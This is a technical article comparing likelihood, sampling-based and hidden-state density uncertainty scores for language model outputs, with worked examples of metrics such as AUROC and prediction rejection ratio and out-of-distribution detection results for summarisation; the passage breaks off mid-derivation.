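# How hidden-state density scores compare with likelihood and sampling-based uncertainty in text generation

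## The three kinds of uncertainty score and how each is computed

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output tends to be fluent even when it is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles. When it was given CNN articles, a common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. An uncertainty score is a number given to each output to warn of such failures, and it should be higher when the output is less trustworthy. With a good score, a system can withhold a doubtful answer, pass it to a person, or flag an input that looks unlike its training data.

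Likelihood scores use the probability that the model gave to its own text. Sampling scores measure how much several answers to the same prompt disagree. Density scores measure how far the model's internal vectors lie from those it produces on a reference collection of text. Ren and colleagues adapted density scores from classifiers to summarisation and translation models, where the scores did very well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) later compared all three kinds on the same question-answering, translation and summarisation tasks, where most density scores did badly.

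Researchers have not agreed on a definition of uncertainty that would determine which kind of score is correct. Vashurin and colleagues accept any score that reflects the relevant property and helps with the task at hand. The scores measure different things, and the differences are easiest to see in how each one is computed.

### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate the next token, it passes the prompt and the text generated so far through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The model then uses the last layer's hidden state for the latest token to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

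The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{l-1}, x).$$

Likelihood scores use these probabilities directly. Density scores use the hidden states from which the probabilities are computed. Sampling scores use the many different answers that one prompt can yield when the system picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

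### Likelihood: MSP and perplexity

The simplest score takes the probability of the whole output and subtracts it from one. It goes by the name of maximum sequence probability, or MSP:

$$U_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - P(y \mid x).$$

Perplexity uses the same probability but averages over tokens first:

$$U_{\text{Perp}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y \mid x)\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means every token had probability 1, and a perplexity of 2 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was 1/2.

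MSP and perplexity are both computed from $P(y \mid x)$, but they can rank two outputs in opposite orders. An output of two tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of 0.64, so its MSP score is 0.36 and its perplexity is 1.25. An output of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35, so its MSP score is 0.65 and its perplexity is 1.11. The ten-token output is therefore more uncertain by MSP but less uncertain by perplexity.

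Length causes the conflict because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long outputs get high MSP scores almost regardless of their content. Dividing by length removes that effect, but as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*, it assumes that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes roughly true, but on a trivia test with short reference answers, a long answer may well be worse, and normalising discards that information.

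Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token. Suppose nine tokens of an answer have probability 0.99 and the tenth, say a surname, has probability 0.1. The perplexity is 1.27, barely above that of the two-token output, even though the surname is the word that matters. MSP is 0.91, which does reflect the problem, but it would be just as high if the unlikely token were a harmless word such as "of". Neither formula accounts for how much a token contributes to the meaning, or separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. For example, a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" gives each sentence a low probability, even though both name the same city.

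### Sampling: sequence entropy and semantic entropy

MSP and perplexity describe one output. Sequence entropy describes the whole range of outputs that the model might have written, by averaging $-\log P(y \mid x)$ over all of them:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum exactly. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^L$ outputs of length $L$, and each would need its own pass through the model, as Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, explain. The usual way out is a Monte Carlo estimate. One draws $K$ outputs at random from the model and averages their negative log-probabilities:

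$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y^{(k)} \mid x).$$

Suppose the model answers one prompt twice, producing the two-token and ten-token outputs from above. Their negative log-probabilities are 0.45 and 1.05, so the entropy estimate is their mean, 0.75 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Malinin and Gales divide each term by the length of its output, which gives 0.22 and 0.11 and lowers the estimate to 0.16. Dividing by length reverses which output has the larger term, the same disagreement as between MSP and perplexity. The estimate is also noisy, because improbable sentences have large negative log-probabilities and a small sample may contain one or none of them.

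Sequence entropy still counts two phrasings of one fact as two different outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to fix this. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the prompt from the model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each entails the other, meaning that one can infer either from the other. A second, much smaller model that has learned to recognise entailment makes this judgement, and it receives the question along with the answers, so that "Paris" can count as equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris".
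3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with three answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate outcomes, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two into one group with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

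When the token probabilities are not available, the shares of the samples can stand in for them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this the discrete variant and report that it performs about as well. Suppose five sampled answers fall into groups of three, one and one. The group shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

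$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}.$$

Five answers with one meaning would give 0, and five answers with five meanings would give 1.61, the highest value possible with five samples.

Papers differ in the last step of computing "semantic entropy". Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to sum to one, then take the ordinary entropy. Vashurin and colleagues weight the logarithm of each group's probability by the group's share of the samples. Kuhn and colleagues' published estimator weights every group equally. In the Paris example, this gives about 1.20 instead of 0.33, because London counts as much as Paris. It therefore helps to check which formula each paper uses before comparing their semantic entropies.

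The grouping step depends on accurate entailment judgements. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their classifier agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage. Entailment is harder to judge in long answers. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) examined answers to 120 questions, averaging more than 20 tokens, and judged about 36.7% of the entailment predictions undesirable. Some groupings are debatable even when the classifier is correct. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about a satellite broadcaster's launch date, where some samples gave the full date and others only the year. A full date entails its year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the samples split into two groups and the entropy rose, although the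 answers did not conflict.

Sampling settings matter too, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature, which controls how often the system picks less probable tokens, can change performance a good deal. Farquhar and colleagues, who used ten samples per question, saw no particular sensitivity.

Two other sampling scores appear often in the comparisons that follow. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) defines DegMat, short for degree matrix, as one minus the average similarity between samples. For the five answers above, DegMat is 0.56 if answers in the same group have similarity 1 and answers in different groups have similarity 0. SAR, from Duan and colleagues, averages negative log-probabilities much as sequence entropy does, but gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of an answer and to samples that resemble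 the other samples.

Samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the team won the 2017 season's title in a game played in February 2018, so a model that alternates between the two years is not making a mistake. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, which is worse for a user. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training data and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly claim to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed, but not consistent errors.

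Semantic entropy is also a property of the prompt rather than of any one answer. Farquhar and colleagues compute it from ten random samples, then use it to judge a separate answer, which they generate at low temperature as the model's best attempt. Lin and colleagues define uncertainty as a property of the input, and confidence as a property of an input together with a specific answer. They argue that confidence better indicates whether that answer is correct. By these definitions, MSP is one minus a confidence. Much of the literature, including LM-Polygraph, evaluates both kinds of score side by side as uncertainty scores.

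*Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) proposes a score that, despite its name, is sampling-based and uses no reference dataset or distribution over hidden states. The method generates several distinct answers to the prompt, and an entailment model compares each with the answer being judged. An equivalent answer scores 1, an irrelevant one ½ and a contradictory one 0. The semantic density is the average of these values, weighted by the generated answers' probabilities. For example, if there are five equally probable generated answers, of which three are equivalent, one is irrelevant and one is contradictory, the result is 0.7. "Density" here means how closely the model's other answers cluster around this one in meaning, so a high value is a good sign, whereas a high Mahalanobis distance is a bad one.

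### Density: distance from reference data

The first step in computing a density score is to reduce a text to a single vector, its embedding. Ren and colleagues use models with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. They average the encoder's final-layer hidden states over the input tokens to get an input embedding, and the decoder's over the output tokens to get an output embedding. For the many newer models that have only a decoder, Vashurin and colleagues average the last hidden states over the generated tokens.

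The next step is to describe where the embeddings of familiar text lie. Ren and colleagues fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding $h$ is then

$$\text{MD}(h) = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu).$$

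This is a squared distance, though the papers here leave "squared" out of the name. It measures how far $h$ is from the mean relative to the spread along each direction. Up to an additive constant, it is twice the negative log-likelihood of $h$ under the Gaussian.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the in-domain mean is zero and the covariance is diagonal, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. For an embedding at (2, 2), MD is $2^2/4 + 2^2/1 = 5$. The point is equally far from the mean along both axes, but the second axis contributes four times as much because in-domain texts vary less in that direction.

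Some texts are far from the in-domain mean only because they are unusual by any standard. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) corrects for that with a second Gaussian, which one fits on broad background text:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \text{MD}(h) - \text{MD}_0(h).$$

Suppose the background mean is also zero, with variance 9 along both axes. The background distance of (2, 2) is $4/9 + 4/9 \approx 0.89$, so its RMD is about 4.11. An embedding at (4.47, 0) also has an MD of 5, all of it along the axis where in-domain texts vary widely, but its background distance is 2.22, so its RMD is 2.78. The two points have the same MD, but (2, 2) has the higher RMD, which marks it as more foreign to the domain.

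Ren and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a negative RMD suggests a text is relatively in-domain and a positive one suggests it is out-of-distribution. In the example, RMD can never fall below zero, because the two Gaussians share a centre and the in-domain one is narrower on both axes. The formula also leaves out a constant that depends on how spread out each Gaussian is. Once this constant is taken into account, a point with an RMD of about 3.0 is equally likely under both Gaussians, so (2, 2) falls on the background side and (4.47, 0) on the in-domain side. The constant is the same for every text, so leaving it out doesn't affect rankings, but it does matter when using zero as a cut-off.

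For the summarisation model, Ren and colleagues fit the in-domain Gaussian on 10,000 examples from XSum, the BBC dataset they had trained it on, and the background Gaussian on 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text. For translation they used 100,000 examples for each. For the output version, they fit the in-domain Gaussian on the embeddings of human-written reference outputs, but the background Gaussian on the embeddings of outputs that the model generated from background inputs, so they didn't need reference summaries of web pages. The generated outputs also include some of the garbled text that a model tends to write when its input is strange, which sharpens the contrast between the two Gaussians.

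Fitting a covariance matrix is the weak point of the method. An embedding with 768 dimensions has a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries, and the formula requires its inverse. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) examined such matrices for two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and found that some directions had almost no variance, around $10^{-12}$. The inverse gives these directions very large weights, so a trivial deviation along one of them can dominate the distance. Outliers among the reference examples also distort the fit by pulling the mean towards them and inflating the covariance.

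Yoo and colleagues propose robust density estimation (RDE), which deals with each problem in turn. RDE first projects the embeddings onto the few directions that explain most of their variation. Yoo and colleagues do this with kernel principal component analysis (PCA), which can also capture curved patterns, while Vashurin and colleagues describe the step simply as PCA, the linear version. RDE then estimates the covariance with the Minimum Covariance Determinant method, which searches for the subset of reference points with the tightest spread and ignores the rest. The score is the Mahalanobis distance in the reduced space.

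A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the second step. Suppose the reference values are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and a stray 30. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 152, so a new value of 10 has a distance of $5^2/152 \approx 0.16$ and looks ordinary. The tightest five of the six values exclude the 30. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 2.5, so the distance of the new value becomes $10^2/2.5 = 40$. The first step, however, can hide an unusual point. Reducing the two-dimensional case above to its direction of greatest variance would lower the distance of (2, 2) from 5 to 1, because the reduction discards the axis on which the point is unusual. Yoo and colleagues built RDE to catch inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier, so using it on generated text applies it to a different problem.

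None of these three formulas measures whether an output is correct. A density score measures how familiar a text is to the model, and a false answer to a familiar question can score as entirely familiar. Averaging makes errors harder to detect, because one wrong name in a thirty-token answer supplies only a thirtieth of the embedding. Token-level density scores, from 2025, try to avoid this limitation. Using density to predict quality assumes that models do worse on unfamiliar material, and how well that holds depends on how much the inputs vary in familiarity.

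### What each score requires

The scores also differ in how much compute they take and in what a user must have to calculate them. The table assumes ten samples for every sampling score.

| Score | Extra generations | Entailment calls | Reference data | Quality labels | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, perplexity | None | None | None | None | Token probabilities |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | Ten | None | None | None | Token probabilities |
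| Semantic entropy | Ten | 18 to 90 | None | None | Token probabilities; text alone for the discrete variant |
| DegMat | Ten | 90, or none if word overlap measures similarity | None | None | Text alone |
| SAR | Ten | None, but many calls to a sentence-similarity model | None | None | Token probabilities |
| MD, RDE | None | None | In-domain text | None | Hidden states |
| RMD | None | None | In-domain text and broad background text | None | Hidden states |

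Ten samples make 45 pairs, and the entailment model judges each pair in both directions, so semantic entropy needs at most 90 calls. It often needs fewer. If two answers mean the same, a third need only be checked against one of them, so ten answers that all agree take nine comparisons, or 18 calls. Kuhn and colleagues consider this a small amount of computation, because each comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. Most of the computation goes into generating the ten answers. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the matrix of entailment probabilities used for semantic entropy can be reused to compute the degree-matrix score.

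With density scores, most of the extra computation happens before any new text is scored. The reference texts must first be run through the model to fit the Gaussians. For the output version of RMD, the model must also generate an output for every background text. In the summarisation set-up that is 10,000 generations, as many as semantic entropy would need for 1,000 prompts. Scoring a new text then takes a little matrix arithmetic on hidden states that the model has already produced, and Ren and colleagues call this added computation negligible.

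Limited access to a model can rule out a score, however accurate it is. Many companies offer their models only as online services, some of which return token probabilities while others return only text. GPT-4's service returned only text when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they devised the discrete variant. Users normally cannot get hidden states unless they run the model themselves, which limits density scores to open-weight models and to companies scoring their own closed models.

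None of the scores in the table needs human judgements of which outputs were good. A density score does need in-domain data, and it is not always obvious which data to use. Ren and colleagues had trained their models on XSum and on a standard translation set, so "in-domain" clearly meant text like the training data. Vashurin and colleagues tested general-purpose models, whose training data span much of the web, and set aside 1,000 training examples from each benchmark dataset for methods that need fitting. A large distance from a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 trivia questions and their answers means that an output is unusual for that set, but the model may still have been trained on similar text.

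## Choosing the target and the measure of success

Researchers test uncertainty scores against two targets. In shift detection, the score should be higher for inputs from an unfamiliar source, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In quality prediction, the score should be higher for worse outputs. Success at one target is weak evidence that a score will succeed at the other.

Shift detection and quality prediction need different labels. For shift detection, the label is the input's source. Ren and colleagues treat test articles from the BBC dataset as familiar and texts from other datasets, such as CNN articles and casual dialogues, as OOD, so nobody has to read the summaries. For quality prediction, a human rater or an automatic quality metric has to score every output.

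The choice of target depends on what the system will do with the score. A system that refuses every unfamiliar input only needs to detect distribution shift. Ren and colleagues call this the most conservative option, but point out that articles from publishers outside the training data may still be worth summarising. In selective generation, the system instead shows an output only when its uncertainty score is low enough, so the score has to predict output quality.

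A detector that is good at spotting out-of-distribution inputs can still fail at selective generation by withholding outputs that were fine. *Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested such detectors on translation and dialogue models, with shifts such as Afrikaans text for a system trained on Dutch. It measured both detection and how well the whole system performed after the detector filtered its inputs. Detectors sometimes removed sentences that the model translated well and kept ones that it translated badly, which made the system worse.

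Density scores can also miss bad outputs on familiar inputs. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the software behind the later benchmark, notes that these scores cannot detect ambiguity in familiar inputs.

Predicting quality also requires deciding what counts as a good output. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks, each with its own definition of a good output. When the model had to answer from supplied documents, an answer failed if annotators had marked any part of it as unsupported by those documents, even if that part was true. When the question was about something that does not exist, an answer passed only if the model rejected the premise. The scores' ranking varied substantially across tasks and models.

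### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies whenever the target has two classes. Despite its name, the easiest way to understand it is through pairs. Draw one case at random from the positive class, which should have high scores, and one from the negative class. AUROC is the chance that the positive case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

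$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i \in +}\,\sum_{j \in -}\left(\mathbb{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[u_i = u_j]\right).$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty score, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank positive and negative cases in the wrong order.

Shift detection treats OOD inputs as the positive cases, while quality prediction, as in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), treats incorrect outputs as positive. Papers report both results as AUROC, so a value of 0.95 means little unless the reader knows which labels the paper used. When output quality is graded, a threshold must first split the outputs into correct and incorrect, and the choice of threshold can affect the result.

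### When shift detection improves quality

A test set of six inputs is enough to show how far the two targets can diverge. Three inputs are familiar and three are shifted, and the outputs in each group have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The density score is 1 for every shifted input and 0 for every familiar one.

The density score's AUROC against the shift labels is 1.0, the best possible. If the system uses the score to withhold half of the outputs, it withholds the three shifted ones, and the average quality of the rest is 0.5. The average over all six outputs is also 0.5, so random rejection would do equally well in expectation. A perfect ordering by quality would keep the outputs at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.77. If an output counts as correct at 0.5 or above, the density score's AUROC against correctness is 0.5, which is chance.

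If the qualities of the shifted outputs change to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, the density score and its AUROC of 1.0 against the shift labels stay the same. But the average quality over all six outputs becomes 0.35, and withholding the shifted half raises it to 0.50. The AUROC against correctness rises to 0.875. A perfect ordering would keep the outputs with qualities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.60. The density score falls short because it withholds a shifted output of quality 0.4 and keeps a familiar one of quality 0.1.

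Shift detection therefore helps selective generation only to the extent that shift lowers output quality. If shifted inputs produce much worse outputs, a score can still remove many bad answers without measuring the quality of each one. The same score is useless if the model performs equally well on shifted and unshifted inputs.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not reflect how much outputs differ in quality. With the threshold at 0.5, outputs of quality 0.4 and 0.0 both count as wrong, so detecting the worse one raises AUROC no more than detecting the other.

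It also doesn't show how many of the flagged outputs are errors, which depends on how common errors are. Some papers therefore add the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the score flags. AUPRC has no fixed chance level. Agnimo and colleagues note that a score that gives every output the same value has an AUPRC equal to the proportion of errors.

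AUPRC depends on the share of positives in a test set, which makes its values hard to compare across test sets. Vashurin and colleagues report both AUROC and AUPRC for individual claims in generated biographies, with unsupported claims as the positive class. MSP had nearly the same AUROC for Arabic claims (0.60) and Russian ones (0.59), but its AUPRC was 0.20 for Arabic and 0.74 for Russian. The AUPRC was higher for Russian because 58.6% of the Russian claims were unsupported, compared with 17.4% of the Arabic ones.

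### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, uses graded quality directly and needs no threshold. It compares every pair of outputs and checks whether the one with the lower uncertainty also has the higher quality. If $C$ pairs agree in this way and $D$ pairs disagree, then for $n$ outputs

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A value of 1 means every pair agrees, 0 means as many pairs disagree as agree, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.25 means 62.5% of pairs agree. An uncertainty score should fall as quality rises, so its raw correlation with quality should be negative. Ren and colleagues flip the sign of such scores so that higher values are better, and the formula above does the same.

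In the first version of the six-input example, three pairs agree and three disagree, so $\tau$ is 0. In the second, seven agree and two disagree. The remaining six pairs have tied scores, so $\tau$ is 5/15, or 0.33. (A common variant adjusts the denominator for ties and gives 0.43.)

When quality has only two values, rank correlation and AUROC measure much the same thing. If no scores tie, $(C - D)/(C + D)$ equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs among those with one correct and one incorrect output. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) makes a similar point about Spearman's $\rho$, another common rank correlation.

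Vashurin and colleagues object that rank correlation gives little idea of how much a user would gain from the score. If the six qualities in the second version were squeezed into a range from 0.80 to 0.89 without changing their order, $\tau$ would still be 0.33, but withholding the shifted half would raise the average only from 0.835 to 0.85. A user might not find that gain worth losing half of the outputs.

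### The quality-versus-abstention curve

The quality-versus-abstention curve shows the gain from abstaining directly. It plots the average quality of the outputs that remain after removing a given fraction, starting with the most uncertain. Random rejection gives a flat line on average. An oracle that knows the true qualities and removes the worst outputs first gives the highest possible curve. The curve is also called a prediction–rejection or quality–retention curve, or an accuracy–rejection curve when each output is either right or wrong.

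The table below gives the points on the curve for the second version of the example, for the density score and for a second score that could come from likelihood. Ranked from most to least uncertain by the second score, the outputs have qualities of 0.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. This score correctly ranks the two worst outputs as the most uncertain, but it ranks the best output third. Some outputs have tied density scores, so the density row gives the average over all ways of breaking the ties.

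| Outputs withheld | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Density score | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second score | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Oracle | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

The second score is as good as the oracle if the system withholds one or two outputs, but with three withheld it is barely better than random and much worse than the density score. The better score depends on how many outputs the system can withhold.

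### Prediction rejection ratio

Comparing dozens of scores by their curves is impractical, so benchmarks usually reduce each curve to one number. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is the area between the score's curve and the random line, divided by the area between the oracle's curve and the random line:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

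AUC is the area under each curve. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and a PRR of 0 matches random rejection. Malinin and Gales call a score with a negative PRR "perverse" because it tends to be higher for the better outputs.

With only six outputs, adding up the gains over random rejection at each step approximates each area. Withholding one, two and three outputs by density score gives gains of 0.030, 0.075 and 0.150, a total of 0.255. The oracle's gains are 0.070, 0.150 and 0.250, a total of 0.470. The density score's PRR is therefore 0.255/0.470, or 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the second score.

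The density score is therefore slightly better by PRR, but the second score is clearly better by Kendall's correlation, at 0.60 to 0.33. The second score makes one large mistake, ranking the best output among the most uncertain. This counts as three wrong pairs out of fifteen in Kendall's correlation. PRR also reflects the size of the mistake, because withholding an output of quality 0.9 sharply lowers the average quality of the remaining outputs. Against the shift labels, the second score has an AUROC of only 0.56, even though its PRR is almost as high as the density score's.

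PRR works with graded quality scores as well as right-or-wrong judgements, which makes it convenient for summarisation and translation. Vashurin and colleagues prefer it to AUROC for their main comparison partly because earlier papers had chosen their correctness thresholds quite arbitrarily.

### Where the curve stops

The PRR values above are calculated only up to three withheld outputs out of six, and the main LM-Polygraph tables also report PRR only up to 50% rejection. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the same limit because rejecting more than half of a real system's outputs would rarely be practical. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) adds that heavy rejection can artificially inflate quality, and *ReDAct* (2026) keeps the 50% limit for the same reason.

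The limit can change the result. Extending the sum in the example to five withheld outputs gives totals of 0.555 for the density score and 1.370 for the oracle, lowering PRR from 0.54 to 0.41. Much of the oracle's extra gain comes from the last step, where only one output remains. With 2,000 test outputs, the far end of the curve is less extreme, but it still depends on a few very confident answers.

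Stopping at 50% also means that the order of the outputs within the more confident half has no effect on PRR, because the system never withholds any of them. A score that was exceptionally good at picking out the most reliable tenth of the answers would not have a higher PRR as a result.

Papers use different limits. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve, while *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% for one speech dataset and the first 30% for another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each. Two papers can therefore report different PRRs for the same score on the same outputs, even when both use the formula above.

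### PRR and the spread of quality

Dividing by the oracle's gain puts test sets of different difficulty on a common scale. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main measure for this reason, describing it as resilient to an imbalance between correct and incorrect answers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) makes the stronger claim that PRR is independent of the underlying model's performance.

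The division removes the overall level and scale of quality. If the six qualities are rescaled to run from 0.80 to 0.89, the density score's PRR is still 0.54, because its gain and the oracle's shrink by the same factor. But withholding half of the outputs then improves the average by only 0.015, down from 0.15. A PRR is therefore hard to interpret without the average quality before and after abstention.

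PRR still depends on how quality is spread across the test set. In the first version of the example, the density score's PRR is 0 because the familiar and shifted outputs are equally good. In the second version, only the quality of the shifted outputs changes, and the PRR is 0.54 even though the density values are the same. A score can therefore be excellent at detecting shift and still have a PRR near zero on one dataset. A high PRR on a mixture of sources also doesn't show that the score can rank the answers within any of them.

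Quality ratings can also be so unevenly spread that a few outputs determine the result. On the XSum summaries in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, the average AlignScore, an automatic rating of factual consistency between 0 and 1, was 0.03 for one model and 0.07 for the other. With averages that low, only a small minority of summaries can have rated highly, so a score's PRR on that task depends heavily on where it ranks them.

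## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Density scores get their best results when detecting inputs unlike the training data. The most detailed evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested one summarisation model and one translation model.

### Summarising news, stories and chats

For summarisation, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, on XSum, the BBC dataset. They fitted Gaussians on XSum and C4 and tested the scores on five other datasets. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom contain news articles, the latter from 38 publications. The other three differ more from BBC articles, as Reddit TIFU consists of informal stories posted to a forum, and SAMSum and ForumSum consist of casual conversations.

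To check this division into near and far shifts, they measured how much each dataset's word sequences overlap with those in XSum's training text. For each sequence length from one to four words, they divided the number of distinct sequences found in both collections by the number found in either, then took the geometric mean of the four ratios. The overlap was 7.3% for XSum's own test articles, 6.2% for CNN/DailyMail, 5.3% for Newsroom, just under 3% for both Reddit TIFU and ForumSum, and 1.2% for SAMSum.

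The table gives the AUROCs. "Input" scores use the embedding of the article, and "output" scores use the embedding of the summary that the model wrote.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Dropout ensemble, ten passes | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
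| Nearest neighbours, input | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Nearest neighbours, output | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| MD, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| MD, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
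| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Chats are easy to tell from BBC articles, and even perplexity scores 0.851 on SAMSum. The methods differ much more on the news datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, perplexity is slightly worse than chance, while output MD reaches 0.944 and output RMD 0.958.

Input MD reaches only 0.651 on the same articles. CNN and BBC articles look much alike, but the model's summaries of them differ more. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, which repeat themselves or drift from the article, look very different from the human-written summaries used to fit the in-domain Gaussian. If so, output MD detects some of these articles because the model summarized them badly, rather than because their text is unusual.

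The nearest-neighbour score does not use a Gaussian. It is the distance from a text's embedding to the 1,000th-closest embedding in the training data. Ren and colleagues judge it worse than MD and RMD, and most of the results in their table support this. But on CNN/DailyMail inputs it scores 0.887, against 0.651 for MD and 0.828 for RMD. They took the value 1,000 from earlier work and did not tune it, so the score might have done better with a different value.

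The dropout ensemble is meant to improve on perplexity by averaging it over several passes of the model. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and leaving it on during generation makes each pass behave like a slightly different model. Ten passes take ten times as much compute as one and raise the AUROC on CNN/DailyMail from 0.424 to 0.497, which is still no better than chance. Five passes reach 0.496.

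This ensemble is the only score in the comparison that uses several generated outputs, and it averages their perplexities without checking whether the outputs agree. The baselines do not include semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues only published the following year. The table therefore shows that density scores beat likelihood scores, but not how well semantic entropy would detect the same shifts. Semantic entropy could easily fail on CNN articles, because it would be zero if the model wrote the same copyright notice in all ten samples.

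### The classifier and its relation to RMD

The strongest score on the news datasets is a logistic regression. Ren and colleagues trained it to tell XSum embeddings from C4 embeddings, and used its raw output for the C4 class as the score. It is a close relative of RMD. Suppose a text is equally likely, before anyone looks at it, to come from either source. If $p$ is the in-domain Gaussian and $p_0$ the background one, the log-odds that the text came from the background are

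$$\log\frac{p_0(h)}{p(h)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{RMD}(h) + c,$$

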